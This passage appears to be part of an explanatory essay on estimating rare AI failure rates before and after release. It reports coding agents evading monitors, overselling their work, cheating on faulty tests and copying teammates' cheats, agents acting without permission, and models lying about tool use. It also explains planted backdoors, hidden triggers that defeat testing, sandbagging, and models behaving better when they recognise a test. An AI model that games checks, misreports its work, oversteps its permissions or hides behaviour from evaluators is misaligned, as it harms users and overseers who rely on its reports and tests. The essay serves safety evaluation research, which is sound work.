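The random split also put rewordings of the same request in both sets. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a request landed in the deployment set was about one in 7,000. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of requests already in the test set. Assigning whole requests to one set or the other would have tested whether it also works for new requests.

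Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the Gumbel-tail method, which would then no longer depend on fixed sentences. The forecast would still depend on the shape of the tail and on whether the proposal model covers the ways the riskiest prompts cause failures. If the proposal model misses some of these ways for a few of the top ten prompts, both the height and the slope of the fitted line could be wrong.

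## Checking estimates against real use

A measured failure rate carries over to real use only if the test contains the same kinds of input in similar proportions and the model fails equally often on each kind in both settings. When only the proportions differ, there is a simple upper bound on how much the rate can rise.

### How far a rate can rise when the inputs change

Sort all inputs into kinds. Let t_k be the share of kind k in the test, d_k its share in deployment, and p_k the model's failure rate on it. The deployment rate is then

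Σ d_k p_k = Σ (d_k/t_k) × t_k p_k ≤ R × Σ t_k p_k

where R is the largest of the ratios d_k/t_k. The last sum is the tested rate. So if no kind of input is more than R times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment rate is at most R times the tested rate.

The failure rate can rise by the full factor R. In the painkiller example, one message in 1,000 gives a child's weight in pounds, and Model B fails on exactly those messages. Suppose a developer measures Model B's failure rate as 0.1% on that traffic, then sells the model to an American pharmacy chain where one message in 10 gives a weight in pounds. R is 100, and the failure rate rises to 10%. Model A's rate stays at 0.1%, so the developer could not have predicted the rise from the tested rate, which was the same for both models.

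The bound quickly becomes uninformative as R grows. The table applies it to the 95% upper bounds from two tests without failures.

| Largest ratio R | Deployment bound after 3,000 clean rollouts | Deployment bound after 300,000 clean rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

R can be large even when each difference looks small, because the ratios multiply. Suppose long conversations, medical topics, languages other than English, attached files and tool use are each three times as common in deployment as in the test, and occur independently. Conversations with all five features are then 243 times as common in deployment.

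If the test lacks some kind of input that occurs in deployment, R is infinite. A tester can exclude such inputs and calculate R for the rest, but must then add the excluded inputs' full share of deployment traffic to the bound. If they make up 1% of traffic, the bound can't fall below 1%, however large the test.

A tester who knows what share of real use each kind of input makes up can reweight the results, as in stratified sampling, to get an estimate instead of a bound. But failures may depend on a detail that nobody recorded, such as the unit of a child's weight. Testers don't need to list the kinds in advance if they draw the test inputs from real use.

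### Replaying past conversations to a new model

OpenAI takes this approach in a method called deployment simulation, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

1. OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next answer. The earlier part of the conversation, including the older model's answers, stays as it was.
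3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
4. A judge model counts the failures in each tracked category. Their share of the answers is the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, the same judge counts failures in real traffic, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The study tracked 20 categories of behavior, such as lying about tool results and writing disallowed sexual content. The main forecasts were for GPT-5.4. The team registered them before the release, then improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts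 for earlier models were retrospective.

This sample of OpenAI's traffic leaves out business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. The forecasts provide little information about failures that occur mainly in those settings.

### How close the forecasts came

The direction of change in a failure rate is the easiest thing to forecast. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had previously caused failures. In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model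 failed on any prompt, so the test showed no change. Across all 20 categories, including some that the difficult prompts didn't cover, the replay was right for 84% of changes at least that large.

According to OpenAI, the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were about ten times as big. The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts in failures per 100,000 answers, from the most accurate to the least.

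| Category | Previous model, real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

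In calculator hacking, the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to release a model.

A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model, did about as well as the replay on average. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. It also did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be.

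To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. The prompts were the same, so any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come mainly from the replay itself, such as from different sampling software or unrealistic tools. These gaps explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The distribution-shift bound doesn't cover these errors, because differences in the replay change how often the model fails on the same input.

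The judge is the same before and after release, so these comparisons can't reveal failures that it misses.

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the test with 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat estimates still correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would fail less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

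### What the replay can't measure

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 12,500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would be absent from about 90% of samples of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling to find such failures.

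New kinds of failure have to be more common before an audit can reliably find them. In a sample of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the team set the threshold at about one in 35,000. A failure that common would appear 20 times on average, and the team assumed its audit would notice anything that appeared at least 10 times. The audit found nothing new, but there is little evidence for the assumption that it would notice such failures. The only new misbehaviour in any of these releases was calculator hacking, which an audit of replayed GPT-5.1 answers would have caught before release.

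A model may behave differently when it recognises an artificial test, but the replay largely avoids this problem. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites, which may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 runs of Codex by its own staff. A separate model then compared real and simulated runs. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator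 had only the conversation to work from, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell the runs apart.

That result shows that the simulated runs look realistic to a model, but not that an agent fails as often in them as in real ones. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 repeated its own past runs with simulated tools, and its misbehaviour rates roughly matched the real ones. But the sample included only runs for which OpenAI had the complete code, and people outside the company may use agents differently.

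Simulated tools also leave an action's side effects and lasting changes untested, a limitation noted in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper on testing customer-service agents. If a simulated tool simply confirms that a record was updated, the test can't show that the real command would have erased it.

### Failure rates in real coding sessions

Researchers can also skip the replay and count failures in past sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) did this for about 8,600 coding sessions at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The study looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the checks on its work without permission, and overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is.

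Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a written rubric. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as damage hard to reverse. To refine the rubrics, Zhang's team read severe cases from 100 random sessions and had a second model argue against each severe verdict. These steps mainly remove false alarms. The judge could still have missed failures, especially ones where the agent left something out.

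| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Zhang's figure of around 2% for each behaviour therefore describes only the SWE-chat sessions. Over both collections, each rate is about 1.1%. A rate of 0.0% here means at most one case, so the upper end of a 95% interval for evasion in Transluce's sessions is about 0.15%, less than a tenth of the SWE-chat rate. The two groups of programmers had very different failure rates, although both were assessed with the same rubrics.

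Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) built the public dataset SWE-chat from open-source projects whose developers had installed a tool that records their sessions with coding agents. About 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues describe these developers as early adopters who may not represent all users of coding agents. The 2% figures are even weaker evidence about private company code.

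A single user also accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases in Zhang's study, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. Agents can evade checks only in sessions that have them, so the rate depends on how many sessions do. Treating the sessions as independent gives an interval of 1.5% to 2.3%, but the design effect from this much clustering would widen it.

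### Incidents without a count of uses

A list of incidents gives the number of known failures but not the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI's public disclosure page described 19 cases of its models and agents misbehaving. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if the 19 cases came from a million runs, and about one in 53 million if they came from a billion.

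The count of failures is also incomplete. OpenAI discovered three of the four cases it added that week only in August or September, although all four had happened in June. Other cases do not appear on the page, including an incident on a German wiki that OpenAI left out because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits there, which could count as one failure or thousands, depending on the definition. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the list of affected websites was growing as more researchers searched for traces of the agents. The count can therefore rise because of more failures, more use or more searching.

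Comparing companies by their incident counts is just as risky. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 cases from public sources. Twenty-one are from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts can't show whose models misbehave more often without the number of runs behind each source. A company that publishes more details will also have more entries.

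Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs, and about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. That is a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the rate in ordinary work was lower. No real conversation triggered the most serious alert.

Dividing the 19 published cases by those tens of millions of runs would not give a meaningful rate, because the two figures cover different activities. In one case, a model made an unauthorised payment during testing rather than ordinary coding work. Testers can still use each case to help decide what to test for.

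### When one agent's failure causes others

Estimates from single agents may not hold for groups, because agents that read each other's work can copy each other's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so no correct solution could pass every test. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, which counted as cheating.

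When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition.

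| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% rate without any example is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Another experiment traced a similar gap to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Small changes in the instructions can therefore affect the cheating rate as much as the presence of teammates.

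Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. Even if those cases were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 3.5%. Vaid also cites a study in which an older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop the spread. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheat in the record cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw six neighbours' unlabelled work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In that comparison, Vaid did not randomly assign agents to have cheating neighbours, so the experiments that controlled what each agent saw are stronger evidence of copying.

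Copying can make failures cluster and also raise the average failure rate. Suppose each agent in a team of 16 has a 0.1% chance of cheating on its own, and every teammate who sees the first cheat has a 94% chance of copying it. About 1.6% of teams will have a first cheat, and about 15 agents will cheat in each of those teams. The overall rate is about 1.5%, 15 times what a test of single agents would show. In teams of 256, the rate would be about 21%.

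This calculation assumes that agents copy rare failures as readily as they copied the cheats in Vaid's experiments, which nobody has shown. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

A test of single agents never includes a teammate's accepted cheat as input, so R in the distribution-shift bound is infinite. Replaying old conversations may not help either, because the new model's own failures would change what its teammates read. Vaid recommends letting agents see each other's graded work during evaluations. Each team is then one trial, so 100 teams of 16 agents provide 100 independent trials, not 1,600.

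## Failures that output samples cannot reveal

Larger samples reveal rarer failures, but some failures will not appear in a sample of any feasible size. The sampled prompts may never include the input that triggers the failure, or the model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Other properties that matter for safety, such as a model's aims, are not frequencies that sampling could estimate.

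### Triggers missing from the sample

If a trigger appears in a share q of inputs, then n independently drawn inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Trigger's share of inputs | Chance that 3,000 inputs all miss it | Chance that 1 million inputs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | almost zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.7% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9997% | 99.9% |

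Someone who plants a trigger on purpose can make it much rarer than this. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ sequences of eight tokens. If people sent eight random tokens at a time, 2.5 billion times a day, any particular sequence would appear about once every 4 × 10²⁵ years. Real messages are not random, so ordinary questions of about that length, such as "How do I get rid of ants?", are far more common, but whoever plants the trigger can choose a sequence that nobody would type by accident.

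A backdoor is a planted trigger together with the behaviour it sets off. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. A test set whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would not have revealed the backdoor. The backdoor survived standard safety training, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect. The experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, but because the researchers planted the backdoor, it does not show that such behaviour arises in ordinary training.

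Planting a backdoor may not take much access. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred malicious training documents were enough for a simple backdoor, and that the number barely grew with model size. Their backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and more complex behaviour might be harder to plant.

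In theory, a backdoor can be impossible to find by testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves this for classifiers. The backdoor relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the output the attacker chose. Otherwise, it works normally. To find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no feasible computation can do.

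A trigger can also be a circumstance instead of a string of text. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The trigger can be something as ordinary as a setting, and no one has to plant it deliberately. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. A change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer who tested only the default setting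 would have missed the change, and customers who turned reasoning off to save money would have received the worse answers.

### Models that recognise a test

The trigger may instead be the absence of a test. Suppose a model recognises a share t of its tests, never fails in those, and fails in the others as often as in real use. If its true failure rate is p, the test will show, on average,

observed rate = (1 − t) × p

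If t is 95%, a true rate p of 1% produces an observed rate of 0.05%. If t is 100%, the observed rate is zero whatever p is, so p can't be estimated from the samples.

The rule of three also gives a weaker bound when the model recognises tests. If it recognises a fraction t of them, only about n(1 − t) of the n rollouts provide evidence, so the 95% upper bound after a clean sample becomes 3/(n(1 − t)). For 3,000 clean rollouts and t = 95%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 2%. Even this weaker bound requires a value for t and assumes that the tests the model failed to recognise are otherwise typical.

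In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it seemed to come from a test. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

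The results ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's closed family scored highest, and stronger models have come out since. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

How far a test understates the failure rate depends on both the AUROC and how readily the model suspects a test. A model that mistakes many real conversations for tests will behave well in those too. In one part of the EvalDetectBench study, six models labelled real coding conversations as tests about half the time. The next table shows the size of this effect, assuming that a model's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width in tests and real use, and that the model never fails when its suspicion exceeds a threshold.

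| AUROC | Real conversations mistaken for tests | Tests recognised | Failure rate in tests ÷ failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 5% | 26% | 0.78 |
| 0.76 | 50% | 84% | 0.32 |
| 0.89 | 5% | 54% | 0.49 |
| 0.89 | 50% | 96% | 0.08 |

If two models are equally able to recognise tests, one that rarely classifies an input as a test would fail about half as often in tests as in real use, while one that does so more readily would fail a twelfth as often in tests as in real use.

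These scores show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards also can't show whether it recognised the test while answering.

Another approach is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but the results vary widely. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and Anthropic reported that the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of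 15 models. It tested responses to cues about a preferred answer, which probably resemble a safety test less than Apollo's scenarios do.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that counting mentions gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, because it can recognise one without saying so. Discarding the runs that mention a test therefore removes only part of the bias. Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 tests, mentions this in 20, and never shows the failure in tests it recognises. Discarding those 20 runs leaves 80, of which the model recognises 60, so the observed failure rate rises only from 20% to 25% of the true rate.

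### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model might recognise every test and behave the same anyway, in which case the observed rate would be unbiased. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed.

In some experiments, intervening on how a model represents or reasons about tests changed its behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to mentioning tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. But it also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who tried similar interventions on open-weight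 reasoning models and found small effects at most. Evaluators therefore have to measure the bias for each model and type of test.

A test can also overstate the failure rate in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has inferred that its actions there have no consequences.

To study models that behave differently when tested, researchers built one that writes Python type hints, which are optional labels in code, when it believes it is being tested and omits them otherwise. The hints reveal this belief even when the model doesn't mention a test, and later work found cases where this happened. Hua and colleagues (2025) showed that adjusting the model's internal activity could make it behave during a test as it would with real users. Kaplan points out that this requires access to the model's internals. It is also uncertain how well the adjustment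 would work on a model that learned to treat tests differently without anyone intending it.

Kaplan cites a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. OpenAI's results showed that replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem for chatbots, but replay can't include situations that have never occurred.

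### Aims and withheld abilities

Output samples may also not reveal a model's aim, which has no frequency to estimate, unlike the failures that test recognition hides. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example in *Returning to ARC*. An AI that only wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look well aligned in every evaluation. A model that wanted to help its users would also do well in those evaluations, and the two could produce the same outputs.

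Bayes' rule shows why more samples would not help. For two possible aims, A and B,

odds of B over A after the test = odds before the test × P(outputs | B)/P(outputs | A)

If both aims lead to the same output probabilities on every sampled input, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, whether the test has 100 rollouts or 100 million. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation equally well.

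Outputs are evidence about a model's aim only if we assume something about how each aim would show in them. Suppose a model with aim B produces revealing outputs in a fraction ε of tests, and a model with aim A never produces similar ones. Then n clean tests multiply the odds of B by (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests and ε = 0.1%, this factor is 0.05, which is fairly strong evidence against B. If ε is one in a million, it is 0.997, which is almost no evidence. The conclusion therefore depends on ε, which clean tests can't determine.

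There are reasons to expect ε to be above zero. Alignment Research Center researchers argue that even a model that is very good at recognising training will sometimes make a mistake. They also describe how a model could act on a harmful aim at random, which requires no recognition. If it did so rarely enough, it would probably never act on the aim in training but would almost certainly do so eventually after release, because it runs far more often then.

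A bad output isn't enough to identify an agent's aim. An agent that deletes a log file could be hiding evidence, or it could have misread an instruction to free up disk space. To find out which, testers need to vary the situation, for example by removing any reason to free up space, and assume that the agent's aim stays the same.

Abilities are easier to establish than to rule out. A model that solves a hard problem it could not have guessed or looked up has the ability, but one that fails may either lack the ability or be withholding it, which researchers call sandbagging. A score of 40% could come from a model that can solve only 40% of the problems or from one that can solve 90% and deliberately fails some. The score is therefore a lower limit on ability, and using it as an upper limit assumes that the test drew out the model's best effort.

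### Why faster estimators do not remove the limit

Importance sampling and splitting can find failures that direct sampling would almost never produce, but only if some signal guides the search toward them. Yang and colleagues, for example, needed a surrogate to train their proposal model, and a hidden trigger may produce no signal that a surrogate can detect.

A search could find an eight-token trigger one position at a time if each correct token made the model slightly more likely to misbehave. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that would take at most 8 × 50,000 = 400,000 tries. If the model's behavior changed only once all eight tokens were right, the search might have to try all 50,000⁸ ≈ 4 × 10³⁷ combinations.

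A silent lock is easy to build in principle. A program can store a hash (a short code calculated from text) of the trigger and compare it with the hash of each prompt. A prompt that differs slightly from the trigger produces a completely different hash, so the program gives no sign that a guess is close. Gradients, partial scores and intermediate stages look the same for every prompt except the trigger.

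Other shortcuts have the same problem. Blending two versions of a model amplifies their differences, but if both versions contain the same backdoor, those differences may be unrelated to it. A Gumbel-tail forecast extrapolates from the query risks of prompts without the trigger, which give no information about the risks of prompts with it.

None of these methods reliably indicates when it has missed the trigger. With importance sampling, for example, a missed trigger is another case of under-coverage that doesn't show up in the weights.

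### The case for estimating from internals

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the failure probability from the network's structure instead of from samples. Suppose a judge flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once, and an analysis of the network finds the feature responsible for each. If the features are independent and each is active 1% of the time, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain no such failure, but the calculation requires only the frequency of each feature, which is easy to measure.

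Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a smaller example with three conditions, each true for one in a million inputs. If they are independent, a failure that requires all three has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. ARC says this estimate takes about three million samples instead of 10¹⁸. A million samples per condition would contain only about one example of each, so the estimate would be rough. Wrongly assuming independence could cause a much larger error. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

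This approach could also help detect a model that only pretends to be well behaved. Testers would define a very broad distribution of inputs, with at least a tiny probability for anything the model might encounter in use, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over that distribution. ARC argues that a rough estimate would be enough if it distinguished such a model from a well-behaved one. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a well-behaved model would hardly ever take one by accident, while a model that sometimes chose them would take them much more often.

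ARC states its general goal as the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an estimator that uses about as much computation as N sampled runs and has a mean squared error no larger than

Var(output)/N

which is the error of the samples themselves. The estimator has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples, though ARC has no formal definition of this. It may also receive an explanation of the network, written in a formal language and about as long as the network's own list of parameters. People would not need to understand the explanation. ARC expects that an estimator that at least matched sampling on every network would do far better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

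Other research uses a model's internals only to detect a property. Kaplan's internal readings of Qwen3.5-9B moved steadily as the share of harmful training advice grew, even though its answers with reasoning on stayed the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models all distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal layers. These results show that internals can hold information that a sample of answers lacks, but they don't give a failure rate. The method also requires examples of the trait, which are unavailable for unknown failures.

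### How far estimates from internals have got

The best results are for untrained networks. Wu and colleagues tested their method on random networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four, it was 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. For rare events in a four-layer network, the method used about as much computation as 5,700 samples and beat every alternative down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often random settings satisfy a random logical formula.

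Trained networks are much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
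| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No method yet matches sampling |

ARC's researchers calculated by hand that the smallest network should fail about once in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. They would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter network "a major research breakthrough", and language models have billions of parameters or more. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd now run a public competition on random networks because trained ones are still too difficult.

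One theoretical obstacle is that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. ARC argues that an estimator doesn't have to work in every case. Training produced the network with a limited amount of computation, so an estimator that followed the training process might gather enough information about why the network works to detect deliberate misbehaviour.

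Analysing a network one layer at a time can also lose essential information. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the next layer repeats the calculation and checks whether the two answers agree. They always will, but an estimator that can't follow the calculation will treat the answers as independent coin tosses and estimate that they agree half the time. If disagreement counted as a failure, the estimator would assign a 50% probability to a failure that cannot happen.

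Examining a model's internals doesn't remove the problem of the input distribution either. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) use a hash function to show that estimation can succeed where search fails. Nobody can find an input that produces a given 256-bit hash, but it is easy to estimate that a random input does so with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. That estimate is right for random inputs, but an attacker who chose the hash by starting from a secret phrase can send that phrase at any time. ARC acknowledges a similar gap for a deceptive model that can predict it will receive a particular input that testers can't construct.

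Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, inspecting the network itself can miss a backdoor. In one simple type of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the random numbers used to set up training. No efficient test can then tell the result from a clean network, even with all the parameters and training data. The proof doesn't cover language models, but it rules out a general guarantee that access to a network's parameters will expose every backdoor.

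The estimate also needs a judge, and it misses any failure the judge cannot recognise. ARC tried activation extrapolation on small trained language models, with mixed results. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, but he still considers the research worthwhile in case other methods fail.

### What sampling and targeted tests can still do

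The limits on sampling matter less for ordinary use. A trigger that appears in a share q of inputs adds at most q to the average failure rate. If a developer takes 300,000 random answers from real traffic and a reliable judge finds no failures, the failure rate in that traffic is probably below 0.001%, even if the model has hidden aims or backdoors. A model's ability to recognise tests doesn't bias this result, because the answers come from real use. But the bound covers only the period and users sampled. It doesn't rule out later failures, such as those caused by an attacker who keeps a trigger secret until next year or a model that changes its behaviour in 2032. If a single failure could be catastrophic, evidence from real use may also come too late.

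Targeted tests can expose some latent failures if testers have a good guess about the trigger. They can change the date in the prompt, turn reasoning off, move from chat to agent tasks, or tell the model that nobody is watching. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat prompts made a model look aligned in chat tests, but testing it as an agent showed that it continued to misbehave. Each change makes an otherwise rare or absent trigger common in the test, so the measured failure rate applies to that condition and needs weighting by how often it occurs.

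Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts do not. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the full ability without the password. A model that deliberately resisted fine-tuning might be harder to unlock than these.

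Fine-tuning is less conclusive as a test for harmful tendencies, because it changes the model under test. Kaplan cites a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. If a model misbehaves after fine-tuning, the tendency may have existed before, or the fine-tuning may have created it. A tester can apply the same fine-tuning to a similar model known to lack the tendency and compare the results, but such a model may not exist.

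Developers can also try to recognise a trigger when it arrives instead of searching for it beforehand. The Alignment Research Center paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* models this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker changes a program's behaviour on one trigger and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender sees the program and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. If the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, the defender can win efficiently whenever the program belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples. The paper also proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for programs in general.
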